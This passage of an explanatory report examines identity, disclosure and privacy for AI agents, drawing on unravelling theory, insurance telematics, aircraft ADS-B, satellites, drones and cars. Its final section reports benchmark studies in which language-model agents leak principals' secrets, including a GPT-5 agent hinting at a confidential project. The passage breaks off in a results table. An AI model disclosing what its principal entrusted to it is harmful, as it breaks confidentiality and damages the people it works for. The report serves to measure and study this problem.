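2. The issuer checks that this person has never had a pseudonym for this marketplace, then signs the unopened envelope. The carbon paper copies the signature onto the sheet.
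3. The applicant takes out the sheet and uses the signed pseudonym in the marketplace.

The issuer knows which applicants have pseudonyms but not which pseudonym each one has. A cryptographic method called a blind signature makes this possible electronically. Applicants should wait a random time before using their pseudonyms, or the issuer could match each new pseudonym to the latest request.

For AI agents, the limit has to apply to principals, since one principal can run thousands of agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends at most one root credential per human, with every agent tied to it. Its proposal would also let other agents see when several agents belong to the same principal. That would expose a seller who writes his own reviews, but also a buyer who uses separate agents to keep his medical purchases apart from his other shopping.

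An anonymous credential can disclose less than a pseudonym. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, like the warhead tests, to show, for example, that a real person is responsible for an agent without showing who. *πCreds* (2026) extends this to private code, so an agent with no record could prove something about its program instead. But an agent won't volunteer a credential showing that it cheated, so if credentials replace the record entirely, agents can leave out their bad conduct, much as Pei's players erase it. Agents with good records will have an incentive to show them, which puts pressure on the rest to show theirs.

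| Form of identity | What a partner learns | Can a cheat start again? |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent legal identity | The principal's name and its record wherever it uses that name | Only through another legal identity, such as a new company |
| Free pseudonym | The record under that name | Yes, at once |
| Pseudonym with an entry fee | The record, and that someone paid | Yes, for another fee |
| Once-in-a-lifetime pseudonym | The whole record in one marketplace, but no legal name | Not in that marketplace |
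| Anonymous credential | Only the certified fact | Yes, unless the issuer limits or cancels credentials |

The once-in-a-lifetime pseudonym comes closest to giving partners what they need without naming anyone, but how well it works depends on how widely it applies. If every car dealer has a separate system, a buyer can cheat each one in turn. A single pseudonym for all shopping gives the cheat only one chance, but a few years of purchases under it may be enough to identify the buyer.

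## Why might voluntary disclosure become impossible to refuse?

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that the pressure to match others' good records can build until everyone discloses, including those with the worst records. Economists call this unravelling. If it happens among AI agents, a principal could fully control what its agent reveals and still have no real choice but to disclose.

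### Five agents with something to prove

Suppose agents sell a translation service whose quality is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, each equally likely. Each agent knows its own quality and can prove it for free or stay silent, but it can't lie. Customers pay a price in dollars equal to the quality they expect.

If nobody discloses, customers pay 3, the average. Agents of quality 4 and 5 are worth more than that, so they prove it. Customers then know that a silent agent's quality is at most 3, and they pay silent agents the new average, 2.

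| Qualities still silent | What customers pay a silent agent | Who discloses next |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.00 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2.00 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.50 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.00 | Nobody |

The worst agent can stay silent, but customers now know what its silence means.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) gives a proof that doesn't rely on these steps. No agent can get less than its quality is worth, because it could always prove that quality. Since customers who reason correctly also don't overpay on average, no agent can get more than its quality is worth either.

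Now suppose that proving quality costs 0.60. Agents 4 and 5 still disclose, and keep 3.40 and 4.40. Their disclosure lowers the value of silence to 2, so agent 3 discloses too and keeps 2.40. That lowers the value of silence to 1.50. Agent 2 would keep only 1.40 if it disclosed, so it stays silent along with agent 1, and the process stops.

Agent 3 is exactly average, and nobody forced it to disclose. It does so only to avoid being mistaken for a worse agent, and this leaves it 0.60 worse off than when nobody could prove anything.

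The same cost can also lead to a harsher result. If customers start out assuming that any silent agent is a 1, agent 2 discloses because it prefers the 1.40 it gets by disclosing to the 1 it would get by staying silent. This makes the customers' assumption correct. How much agents disclose can therefore depend on what customers are used to inferring from silence.

### What stops it

Milgrom assumed that a buyer can detect when a seller is withholding something. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, argued that company managers can withhold earnings forecasts because investors can't be sure they have any. Suppose disclosure is free but half the translation agents, of all qualities, have no proof to offer. Agents 1 and 2 can then withhold their proof and pass as agents that have none, and customers pay a silent agent 2.57. Claiming to have no proof is less believable when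 proof is more common. If only a tenth of agents lack it, customers pay a silent agent 1.71, and agent 2 does better to disclose.

Unravelling can also fail because the evidence exposes something that others can exploit. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) uses this to explain why managers disclose selectively. In the territorial dispute, a strong side 2 refused inspections for the same reason, so a refusal didn't mark a country as weak. Methods that make disclosure safer can make it harder to refuse. Conditional disclosure, for example, removes the danger of exploitation, so a country can no longer use that danger as an excuse.

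Whether the parties are pushed into revealing their price limits depends on how they bargain. In the car sale, a buyer who proves that his limit is 8,200 dollars gains nothing if the seller can then demand exactly 8,200. But if the two sides split the difference between their limits, and the seller's limit is 8,000, this buyer pays 8,100, which is less than a seller would want from a buyer whose limit is unknown. Buyers with low limits would therefore prove them first, and the seller would infer higher and higher limits for those who stayed silent.

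### From consent to compulsion

In *Unraveling Privacy*, the law professor Peppet (2011) applied this reasoning to personal data. Most proposals for privacy law try to give people more control over information about themselves. Peppet argues that this control can't protect people once they can easily share verified facts, because even someone with sole control over his records can be pressured to disclose them.

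He imagines a "personal prospectus", a file of verified bank, health, tax, education and criminal records that its owner can share with a click. At first, people with good records share theirs to get a discount. Later, people with ordinary records share theirs so that nobody thinks they have something to hide. An executive at a company installing iris scanners in León, Mexico, expected the same pressure, saying that "opting out actually puts more of a flag on you."

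One of Peppet's students felt this pressure when another woman was telling every employer who interviewed her that she didn't want children in the next five years. Although nobody had asked her, the student felt she had to say something similar, or employers would draw their own conclusions.

Peppet admits that the harm is hard to define. A critic can say that a bad driver has no right to make careful drivers pay for his accidents. That reply is fair in the case of agents 4 and 5, but not in the case of agent 3, who hides nothing discreditable and is still penalized.

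### Would an AI assistant give its user a reference?

AI Frontiers' *Opt-In Surveillance Is Approaching* (2026) extends the argument from driving and health records to character. People give AI assistants access to their messages, accounts and daily lives because this makes the assistants more useful. An assistant with this access could attest that its user is reliable at work, honest with money or committed as a partner. Users with flattering references would show them to employers, landlords and dates, and eventually anyone without a reference would look suspicious.

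According to the essay, the internet hasn't already caused this because references take effort to collect and people can choose what they put online. But an assistant could write a reference in seconds from a much fuller record. A user might try to switch the assistant off before behaving badly, but employers would then give more weight to references from assistants that see everything.

Most of this is a forecast. People give assistants such as Muse broad access, but the essay offers no example of an assistant vouching for its user to an employer or landlord, or of anyone being disadvantaged by refusing such a reference.

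The weakest step is the claim that others would believe the reference. Unravelling requires evidence that the sender can't fake. A payment history can meet that standard, but calling a user honest is a judgement, and the company making it wants to keep that user as a customer. Users would probably abandon an assistant that wrote damning references. If every assistant learned to write favourable ones, readers would learn little from the praise.

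Announcing good news about oneself can backfire even when the news is true. Harbaugh and To (2005) studied cases where the listener also has some private information about the speaker. Among speakers who share a piece of good news, the least impressive have the most to gain from announcing it, so announcing it can make a speaker look worse.

The essay's present-day examples are credit scores and car insurance. FICO, the American credit score, shows how hard life can be without a score, but not how a voluntary score becomes compulsory. Peppet distinguishes sorting, in which firms judge people from data they have gathered about them, from signalling, in which people offer the data themselves. Credit files are an example of sorting, because credit bureaus compile them without waiting for borrowers to volunteer data.

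Zhima Credit, which the Chinese company Ant Group launched in 2015, is a better match for voluntary disclosure because people choose to join. High scores bring benefits such as priority for loans. The platform claims more than 700 million authenticated users, according to AI Frontiers, but that figure doesn't indicate how many people share their scores or how businesses treat people who have none.

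### Drivers who say no

Car insurance provides much better evidence. Many insurers offer discounts to drivers who let a device or phone app record how they drive, a practice called telematics. AI Frontiers reports that over 21 million American drivers share such data, with discounts of up to 40%. Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade magazine, gives a matching number of drivers for 2024 and reports growth of 28% a year since 2018, which implies just under 5 million drivers in 2018.

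DeLong (2025) points out in *Insurance Companies Claim Telematics Will Save You Money on Auto Insurance* that 30% or 40% is the largest discount a driver can get for sharing driving data. A Maryland Insurance Administration (2025) survey of large insurers found that 31% of telematics policies became cheaper at renewal in 2023, 24% became more expensive and 45% didn't change. Enrolment had grown by about 45% in two years, but DeLong calculates that still only about 13% of drivers were enrolled.

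In *Buying Data from Consumers*, Jin and Vasserman (2021) examined why so many drivers decline to let insurers track their driving. They used records on more than a million drivers from a large American insurer, covering 22 states between 2012 and 2016. New customers could accept a tracking device for up to six months in return for possible discounts. Only about 10% to 20% completed the programme.

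Unravelling began as the theory predicts, because safer drivers were more likely to join the monitoring programme. In the six months after monitoring ended, drivers who had completed it made 22% fewer claims than unmonitored drivers. But the insurer charged drivers who refused the same base price as those who joined, before monitoring discounts.

Jin and Vasserman estimate that being monitored bothered the average driver as much as losing 93 dollars. This figure includes lost privacy, the effort of driving more carefully and the nuisance of deciding, and it corresponds to the 0.60 in the translation example. Competition also helped keep refusal possible, because an insurer that penalised it would have lost customers to rivals. In the three states where the researchers studied competition, no rival had a monitoring programme until late 2016. Drivers might have less protection in a market where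 every insurer wants the data.

Other markets have also stopped short of full disclosure, for reasons that Peppet collects:

- Before American law required nutrition labels, makers of low-fat salad dressing used them and makers of fattier dressings often didn't. Shoppers couldn't tell whether an unlabelled bottle was slightly worse than the labelled ones or much worse.
- When colleges made it optional to submit scores on the SAT, an admissions test, some Black and female applicants withheld respectable scores. The researchers suspected that these applicants had come to see the test as unfair.

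*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) found that senders in a laboratory game revealed good news and hid bad news, and that many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

Software could weaken several of these obstacles to disclosure. An agent that handles thousands of deals gets plenty of feedback about what silence usually means. It can also read a whole record, whereas Milgrom showed that a seller facing a buyer with limited attention can report only the few most favorable facts. And an agent can send its logs at almost no cost. Its principal may still mind being watched, and the 93-dollar figure suggests this can matter a good deal.

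### Proving one fact and no more

How well an anonymous credential protects a principal depends largely on what the other side has to decide.

*Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) considers a buyer with only a few options. In one version of its example, quality is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, and the seller profits only if the buyer takes the full package. The buyer will take it if she expects a quality of at least 3/4. The seller needs to prove only that quality is above 1/2, because the average quality between 1/2 and 1 is 3/4. A seller whose package has quality 0.6 therefore makes the sale, and one whose package has quality 0.9 has no reason to reveal more.

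A landlord deciding whether to accept a tenant is in much the same position. But Shishkin and colleagues note that the same situation can also lead to full disclosure if the buyer treats anything vague as bad news.

A narrow proof is less protective when the other side can adjust the price. If customers pay for exactly the quality they expect, translation agents of quality 4 and 5 won't settle for proving that they are "at least 3", so customers will read "at least 3" as 3. Milgrom made the same point about a product that "meets or exceeds" a standard. Cheaper proofs can even lead more agents to disclose. If a new credential cut the cost of proof from 0.60 to 0.10, the agent of quality 2 would have to disclose as well.

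### Rules against asking and rules against using

Law can limit unravelling in three ways, which Peppet calls "don't ask", "don't tell" and "don't use". American employers, for example, may not ask job applicants about disabilities. A ban on asking does little to limit unravelling, because applicants with favourable answers can volunteer them.

In theory, a ban on disclosure would work better. American banks are not allowed to publicise their examination results, because if some did, customers might leave the banks that stayed silent. But ordinary people have a right to talk about themselves, and even under a ban the information may come out indirectly. Some American colleges promise to ignore whether applicants need financial aid, for example, but they can favour those who apply early under a binding agreement, who tend to be better off.

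Peppet prefers bans on the use of disclosed information. In 2008 the United States barred health insurers from using genetic information to set premiums, so a customer with excellent test results gains nothing by sending them in. AI Frontiers is largely right that privacy law can't stop people from choosing to disclose, but a ban on use applies to the recipient and removes the reward that starts the process.

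In the translation market with a disclosure cost of 0.60, a ban on use would return every agent to 3. Agents 1, 2 and 3 would gain, while agents 4 and 5 would lose 0.40 and 1.40. Peppet expects the people with the best records, who are often the most influential, to oppose such bans.

A ban on using driving data would also give up an improvement in safety. Jin and Vasserman found that drivers became about 30% safer while their insurer monitored them, and that this accounted for 64% of the programme's total benefit. The case for a ban is stronger for genetic data, because people cannot improve their genes by trying harder.

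A rule against rejecting applicants for withholding a reference is difficult to enforce because the employer can always give another reason. Enforcement may be easier when the employer's agent makes the decision, because a regulator could send the agent thousands of pairs of applications that are identical except that only one includes a reference, and compare its answers.

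## What has sharing position and intent cost where it prevents collisions?

Since 2020, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has required almost all aircraft near busy American airports to broadcast their positions, so pilots there cannot opt out as drivers can with an insurer's tracking device. Satellites, drones and some cars also share where they are or where they plan to go, so there is now plenty of evidence of what happens to such data. Only some of it comes from autonomous machines, such as Starlink satellites, which avoid other objects automatically, and delivery drones, which mostly fly themselves. People still control most aircraft and cars, so those cases show how others use safety data once it exists, but not how software agents behave.

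### What aircraft broadcast

The aviation system is ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast). An aircraft with ADS-B Out works out its position from navigation satellites and transmits it about once a second, along with its altitude, speed and an identifying code. An aircraft with ADS-B In can receive what others transmit. The signal is unencrypted, so a hobbyist on the ground with a cheap receiver can read it too.

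The FAA requires ADS-B Out above 10,000 feet and around busy airports, but it doesn't require ADS-B In anywhere. Pilots in that airspace must therefore disclose their own positions but may not be able to see anyone else's. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* (2026), a receiver and display cost about $1,500 to $3,000. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, has recommended 17 times since 2006 that they be required.

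The Eno Center also cites a study of accidents between 2013 and 2017 in which aircraft with ADS-B In had 53% fewer accidents for the amount they flew and 89% fewer fatal ones. Owners who pay for optional safety equipment are probably more careful in other ways, so the receivers may not account for the whole difference.

### The Washington collision

On 29 January 2025 an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River in Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The helicopter was not sending ADS-B Out. Federal rules let military aircraft leave it off during sensitive government missions, and the Pentagon counted this flight as one because of its route and landing sites, although its purpose was a pilot's annual evaluation.

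The NTSB concluded that secrecy did not cause this crash. Its chairwoman, Homendy, explains in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that the helicopter's transponder was still answering requests from radar, so the controller could see its position and speed, and ADS-B Out would hardly have changed when his alarm went off. She adds that the airliner had no ADS-B In, so its crew couldn't have received a broadcast from the helicopter.

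The NTSB simulated the warnings that better equipment would have given. The table sets them beside the warnings that the crews actually received.

| Seconds before the collision | Warning | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | ADS-B In alert on the airliner, giving the helicopter's direction and distance | The airliner had no receiver |
| 48 | Traffic alert on the helicopter pilots' tablets | The pilots were probably not looking, and couldn't have heard it |
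| 35 | Second ADS-B In alert on the airliner | The airliner had no receiver |
| About 20 | "Traffic, traffic" from the airliner's existing warning system | The crew heard it, but it gave no direction |
| About 20 | The controller asks the helicopter crew if they can see the jet | They replied that they could |

ADS-B In would thus have given the airliner's crew their first warning about 40 seconds sooner. A receiver can help even when the other aircraft isn't broadcasting, because American ground stations can relay that aircraft's radar position to the receiver. The crew would have known where to look, though they might still not have avoided the collision.

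The pilots' tablets could display ADS-B broadcasts from other aircraft. But the pilots were flying low at night in goggles, probably with the tablets strapped to their thighs, and the tablets' sound didn't reach their helmets. Disclosing more would not have helped, because the crew had no practical way to notice the extra information.

The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) attributes the collision mainly to a helicopter route that ran directly beneath an approach path and to the FAA's neglect of earlier warnings about it. According to Homendy, helicopters on two Washington routes came within 500 feet of aeroplanes 348 times between January 2018 and February 2025. The FAA had data on these encounters but didn't analyse them properly. Deleting every position once an aircraft had landed would have made that analysis impossible, so keeping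 the data has its own safety value. But an analyst looking for dangerous routes doesn't need to know who owns the aircraft.

### From safety signal to landing bill

Anyone can usually find out who owns an aircraft. The code in its ADS-B broadcasts normally stays the same for years, and the FAA's public registry links that code to an owner. Websites collect the broadcasts from thousands of volunteers' receivers, show the flights live and keep a record of them. Jack Sweeney, a student, used such data to post the movements of Elon Musk's private jet on Twitter, which suspended the account in December 2022, soon after Musk bought the company.

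The FAA offers private owners temporary codes that the public registry doesn't list, and a law passed in 2024 lets owners ask the agency to withhold their personal details. An observer can still guess whose aircraft it is if one with an unfamiliar code leaves the airport where a celebrity keeps a jet of the same model. People who copied the registry before an owner's details were withheld still have those details.

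Airports also use ADS-B broadcasts to charge landing fees. A receiver can log each landing, and the airport can look up the aircraft's owner and send a bill. In *Airports Object To ADS-B Landing Fee Limits In Safety Bill* (Ryan, 2026), the head of an airport executives' association defends the practice as a way to collect fees that pilots already owe, which help pay for safety projects. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) replies that the government promised pilots it would use ADS-B only for safety and efficient use of airspace.

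Some pilots have threatened to switch ADS-B off to avoid the fees, though no effect has been measured so far. If they did, other aircraft would stop receiving their positions, so using the data for billing would damage the cooperation that produced it. The airports consider this irresponsible of the pilots, while AOPA sees pilots' reluctance as a reason to stop the billing.

Louisiana, Montana and Florida have restricted the use of ADS-B data to bill pilots. *Louisiana Governor Signs Ban on ADS-B Billing* (Ryan, 2026) describes a law that took effect on 1 August 2026. It bars the use of ADS-B data to calculate or collect fees or taxes from private flights by aircraft under 12,500 pounds, with fines of up to $500 per violation. Airports can still charge for landings, but they must identify the aircraft some other way. Louisiana's airport managers opposed the law. They said they used the data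 to check operations and run existing fee programmes, and knew of no airport in the state that used it to charge noncommercial private flyers.

In April 2026, the House of Representatives voted 396 to 10 for the ALERT Act, an aviation safety bill that contains a broader rule. Section 105 would stop public and private bodies from using ADS-B data to raise revenue from an aircraft's owner or operator without consent. Ryan (2026), in *Consumer Group Targets ADS-B Billing Restriction in ALERT Act*, reports that the section would also generally stop officials from opening a civil investigation based only on ADS-B data. The consumer group in the title calls the billing restriction "a tax break for the jet-set". The Congressional Budget Office expects the lost revenue to be small.

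These rules ban certain uses of the data, as the American rule on genetic data in health insurance does. This approach suits aviation because the disclosure has to continue. But the rules cover only the uses that lawmakers thought of. Section 105 would not stop a stranger from following a particular jet, and the word "only" would allow an investigation that starts with a tip and then turns to flight records.

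It isn't clear whether Section 105 will become law. On 7 December 2026 House and Senate leaders agreed to merge the ALERT Act with the Senate's ROTOR Act, which contained no limit on billing. *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (Walsh, 2026) lists the main provisions, and a billing limit isn't among them. Aircraft that must send ADS-B Out would also need ADS-B In by the end of 2031. The military could no longer use its exemption for routine or training flights, or for carrying federal officials, though special missions would keep an exception. Both chambers still have to vote on the bill, probably as part of a larger year-end package, before it goes to the president.

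Under the deal, auditors would also compare how often agencies used the exemption before and after the change, and the FAA would have to review every exception each year, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026). These checks are sensible when a party sometimes has good reason to withhold its position, because an exemption that nobody reviews can expand to cover flights as routine as a pilot's annual test.

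### Satellites that move without warning

Satellites are a closer parallel to autonomous agents. SpaceX operates more than 11,000 Starlink internet satellites. According to a company filing quoted in Privett's *Reply To*, they performed over 1,000 "automated collision avoidance maneuvers per day" in 2025. SpaceX's reports to the American communications regulator suggest about 800 a day for nearly the same period, so the company may have counted maneuvers differently in the filing and the reports.

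Those reports give totals for each half-year. The first two totals below come from Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025), the third from Alta Grove's *SpaceX*, and the fourth from the report SpaceX (2026) filed in July.

| Six months to the end of | Avoidance manoeuvres |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | 50,666 |
| May 2025 | 144,404 |
| November 2025 | 148,696 |
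| May 2026 | 207,152 |

De Selding points out in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May* that SpaceX had also lowered the risk at which its satellites move, so the jump in early 2025 doesn't mean that space became three times as dangerous. The satellites now move when the chance of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, while the industry standard is 1 in 10,000. If every manoeuvre in the latest year had been right at SpaceX's threshold, staying put would have caused about 0.1 collisions, or one every nine years. Some of the approaches were riskier than that, but most of the manoeuvres were precautionary.

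Part of the caution comes from missing information. Outside observers can locate a satellite by radar and predict its path until it fires its thrusters. Operators can provide the missing information by sharing an ephemeris, a table of the satellite's expected positions and speeds that includes planned manoeuvres. This mostly discloses the operator's intent, since others can already see roughly where its satellites are.

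SpaceX publishes its satellites' predicted paths (ephemerides) every hour. Its satellites encountered about 650 other manoeuvring satellites in 2026, and only about half of the operators shared such data, according to WFTV's *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions* (2026). Over six months, SpaceX counted about 164,000 close approaches within four hours of another satellite's unannounced manoeuvre.

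Shared data can also be wrong. SpaceX has received predicted trajectories (ephemerides) that show satellites falling to Earth when they are in stable orbits, and others that greatly understate the uncertainty of the prediction. Understating the uncertainty is probably worse than sharing nothing, because the other operator may conclude that it does not need to move. Some operators share only before a planned manoeuvre, or so late that nobody has time to check for conflicts.

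SpaceX has a stake in disclosure rules, because it has far more satellites than anyone else and wants regulators to make its rivals report as much as it does. Its manoeuvre counts also don't measure how much risk comes from secrecy, because they include manoeuvres to avoid debris, which has no operator to share anything. The ten satellites that Starlink dodged most often in the latest half-year accounted for only 6.5% of its manoeuvres.

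#### The close approach of December 2025

On 10 December 2025 a Chinese rocket launched nine satellites from Jiuquan. Three days later Michael Nicolls, who runs Starlink, said one of them had passed about 200 metres from a Starlink satellite at an altitude of about 560 kilometres. He blamed operators who don't share their orbital data, and said nobody had coordinated the launch with the operators of satellites already in orbit.

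Ma reports the replies in *Chinese operators respond after SpaceX flags satellite close approach*. The launch company, CAS Space, said it always chooses launch times to avoid known satellites and debris. It added that if the approach happened about 48 hours after the satellites separated from the rocket, the launch was over and any coordination was the satellite operators' job. Cao Meng, a vice-president of Emposat, which tracked and controlled nearly all of the nine satellites, questioned the reported distance because American estimates of Chinese satellites' positions come from outside observation. He also said that SpaceX was using the episode to press others to publish their data, and that governments should settle the rules.

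None of this is a denial that the operators had kept their plans to themselves. Cao's doubt about the 200-metre estimate supports SpaceX's general point, since a shared ephemeris would have made the estimate more reliable. But CAS Space's reply shows a separate problem. A launch company, a tracking company and several satellite owners each had part of the task, and no binding international rule specified which of them should contact SpaceX.

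#### Cooperating without publishing everything

Operators rarely explain why they withhold their plans, but military secrecy is one likely reason. SpaceX's list of the satellites it dodged most often includes one of China's Yaogan satellites, which Western analysts believe are used for reconnaissance. A rival that knew such a satellite's path in advance would know when to hide things. *SpaceXAI's Plan To Deal With Starlink Collisions Is Facing An International Obstacle* (Sayers, 2026) notes that some American, European and Japanese operators also refuse to share, so secrecy isn't limited to China and Russia.

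Partial disclosure can be enough to avoid a collision. In October 2025 China and NASA coordinated for the first time to avoid one, and according to Sayers neither told the other more than it had to. Some operators object less to sharing data than to dealing with a private company, so the United Nations space office has acted as a go-between, as Alta Grove reports. Cryptographers have proposed calculating the risk of a collision without either operator revealing its orbit.

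SpaceX uses a convention to reduce the need for messages. When another operator's satellite has to pass through Starlink's orbits, the other operator is responsible for moving it while the approach is still far off, and Starlink is responsible for moving its own satellite as the satellites get close. If the other operator does nothing, Starlink still has time to move. The two operators don't have to discuss each encounter, and they avoid the danger that both satellites dodge in the same direction. Starlink still needs to know the other satellite's path.

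### Drones that reveal their pilots

Since 2024, the FAA has enforced a rule requiring American drones to carry Remote ID, an equivalent of ADS-B. About once a second, a drone with built-in Remote ID broadcasts an identifier, its position and speed, and the position of the person controlling it. Anyone nearby can read the broadcast with a suitable phone app. Only the FAA can link the identifier to a name and address in its registry, but it may share those details with the police.

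The pilot's position is shared so that the police can find someone who flies a drone near an airport or a crowd. It does little to prevent collisions between drones. Many hobbyists objected that an angry stranger could find them just as easily.

Tyler Brennan, a drone pilot who owned a racing-drone shop, argued that the rule amounted to constant tracking without a warrant, in breach of the Fourth Amendment. A federal appeals court rejected his challenge in *Brennan v. Dickson* (2022). It reasoned that people who fly drones in the open air generally can't expect to keep the location of the drone or its controls private during the flight. The broadcast also stops when the flight ends.

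The judges allowed the disclosure based on the rule as written, before it had produced much data. They left room for a later challenge if the police stored broadcasts to follow a pilot over a long period, or used them to locate someone inside a home. The FAA had originally proposed a more intrusive rule, which would also have required drones to report over the internet to private companies that would keep the data for six months. It dropped this requirement from the final rule.

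Remote ID gives everyone nearby the same information, whether or not they are flying anything. Delivery companies use a more selective method to keep their drones apart. In July 2024 the FAA authorised two of them, Wing and Zipline, to fly in the same airspace near Dallas without human observers watching the drones. Their planning systems follow an industry standard that works roughly like this:

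1. Before a flight, a company's system describes the route as a set of blocks, each covering a volume of airspace for a period of time.
2. It asks a shared index whether any other flight might overlap with those blocks. The index records only which system manages a flight and roughly where and when it will be, without the detailed route.
3. If there may be an overlap, the company's system requests the details directly from the other company's system.
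4. It changes the route or the time if necessary, then enters its own flight in the index.

The two systems don't need a shared record of what the drone is carrying or who ordered it. A company whose routes never come near its rivals' routes has little reason to receive their plans. Red and Blue could use the same method for their delivery vans, exchanging detailed plans only for the streets they both intended to use.

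This system is weak because each company decides what to ask about. A company's software could claim to be planning flights over the whole city all day and collect most of its rivals' plans. A few weeks of those plans would reveal where the rivals' customers live. The seller who found a buyer's limit with 13 trial offers used a similar method. The index operator could limit or log such requests, but it would then have to monitor the companies that use the index.

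### Cars that keep changing their names

Some cars broadcast their position, speed and direction up to ten times a second so that nearby cars can warn their drivers of a possible crash. Volkswagen has sold such cars in Europe since 2019. A permanent identifier in these messages would let anyone with enough roadside receivers follow a car everywhere, so engineers gave the cars changing pseudonyms, which, unlike those in a reputation system, are meant to prevent anyone from building a record.

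Brecht and colleagues describe the American design in *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (2018). Each car receives 20 certificates a week, which prove that its messages come from a genuine car without naming it. Several organisations share the work of issuing them, so that no single one can link the certificates to a particular car, but together they can shut out a car that sends false messages. If a car switches certificates every five minutes, as is usually planned, it has to start reusing them after 100 minutes on the road that week.

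Reuse is a small problem compared with the messages themselves. A car travelling at 108 kilometres an hour moves only three metres between messages. If a car called A disappears and a car called B appears three metres further on, at the same speed and in the same lane, an eavesdropper can easily tell that they are the same car. Wiedersheim, Ma and colleagues simulated this in *Privacy in Inter-Vehicular Networks* (2010) and found that someone who could receive every message sent in an area could reconstruct long stretches of most cars' journeys, even though the cars changed names.

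Few eavesdroppers could afford to cover a whole city, but even a few receivers can show roughly where a vehicle is. Petit and colleagues (2015), in *Connected Vehicles: Surveillance Threat and Mitigation*, tracked a security vehicle around a Dutch university campus using receivers at two junctions. They could tell which part of the campus it was in 78% of the time and which road it was on 40% of the time. These figures would probably be lower in a city with equally sparse receivers, because the study tracked one vehicle on a small site where there were few places it could be.

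A car could hide a change of name by staying silent for a while first. But in five seconds of silence at that speed, it would travel 150 metres without sending the messages that warn other cars about it. An eavesdropper is most likely to mix up cars at a junction, where many are close together, but the warnings also matter most there. Changing names more often doesn't resolve this conflict between privacy and safety.

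### Who gets what, and for how long

These systems all help machines avoid each other, but they disclose very different amounts.

| System | Recipient | Precision | Identity | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADS-B | Anyone with a receiver | Exact position about every second | Usually a lasting code that a public registry links to an owner | No technical limit; websites keep histories |
| Starlink ephemerides | Anyone who obtains the published data | Planned path, updated hourly | A named satellite | No technical limit |
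| Remote ID | Anyone nearby | Exact position of drone and pilot about every second | An identifier that only the FAA can link to a person | No technical limit on receivers |
| Drone flight-plan sharing | Companies whose flights may conflict | Blocks of airspace and time | The system managing the flight | Needed until the flight ends, but recipients can keep copies |
| Car safety messages | Anyone in radio range | Exact position up to ten times a second | A pseudonym that changes every few minutes | No technical limit |

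Who receives an agent's position and intent depends mainly on how much time it has to identify them. A car approaching a blind junction can't look up who else is coming and ask for their plans, so it has to broadcast to everyone. A delivery drone that files its route before take-off can find out who needs to know. Agents that negotiate or plan ahead are usually more like the drone, which suggests that they could often do without broadcasting. An agent that reacts to sudden changes in a market or a power grid might not have time to find out who needs the information.

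Planning ahead also lets drones share their positions less precisely. A rival that knows which block of airspace a drone will occupy for ten minutes learns less than one that sees the drone's exact position every second, but no other aircraft can use that block during those ten minutes. In a crowded city, larger blocks would mean fewer flights.

Aviation discloses more about identity than collision avoidance needs. To predict where an aircraft is heading, a pilot has to know that two signals a second apart came from the same aircraft, but not who owns it. The owner's name matters to airports, tax collectors and the police, but a system can make it available to them without making it public, as Remote ID does. ADS-B instead broadcasts a lasting code for each aircraft that anyone can receive, and the FAA and Congress have since had to add temporary codes and a way for owners to request privacy.

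A sender cannot make recipients delete what it has broadcast. The pseudonyms used by cars come closest to a technical remedy, but a determined eavesdropper can often defeat them. For the other systems, protection against later use depends on laws such as Louisiana's, which took effect six years after the FAA made ADS-B Out compulsory.

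## How much private data do language-model agents leak when they work together?

Engineers decide in advance what an aircraft or a delivery drone will disclose, but an agent built on a language model decides with every message. It can choose badly, as ChatGPT did when it revealed everyone's Secret Santa gifts in an email to the whole group. Since 2025, researchers have been measuring how often agents leak private information, meaning that they disclose it without the principal's permission or when the task does not require it. Research groups count leaks differently, so their percentages are hard to compare.

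### Negotiations that turn on a secret

*MAGPIE* (Juneja, Albalak and colleagues, 2025) presents 158 tasks, written by a language model, in which the secrets are relevant to the task, because irrelevant secrets are easy to keep. In one task, three research teams divide 200 processors. The language team's agent can say openly that the team needs at least 75. It should not reveal that with 85 the team could deliver 15 days late, for a penalty of 10% of the contract, because a rival could then argue that the language team's work can wait.

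Groups of two to four agents talked for up to ten rounds, with instructions that listed their secrets and the penalty for revealing each one. GPT-4o revealed secrets in 16.0% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27.4%. When the instructions also told agents to question each other, the rates were 59.9% and 50.5%. The paper calls these conversations non-adversarial, but the instructions to question others also promised extra points for extracting their figures, so the higher rates are a fair guide to leakage in hard bargaining but not in friendly teamwork.

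Agents leak private data partly because models don't always recognise what is private. GPT-4o classed 25.2% of the private facts as safe to share, compared with 10.2% for human volunteers. It gave away a secret only 5.7% of the time when its instructions named the secret and someone asked for it outright, but 54.3% of the time when the instructions said only that some of the information was private.

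A later version of *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) used 200 harder tasks for three to seven agents. The agents could solve each task if they knew each other's secrets, but not simply by leaving the private facts out. In one task, a public official's agent wants a quick deal on renewable energy because of a planned data centre, which a confidentiality agreement forbids it to mention. An agent running on GPT-5 tried to hurry the power company by saying that a "new mega project" was coming.

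The table gives the share of all private facts that agents leaked, with and without instructions saying which facts were secret.

| Model | Not told which facts were secret | Told which facts were secret | Full disclosures when told |
|---|---|---|---|
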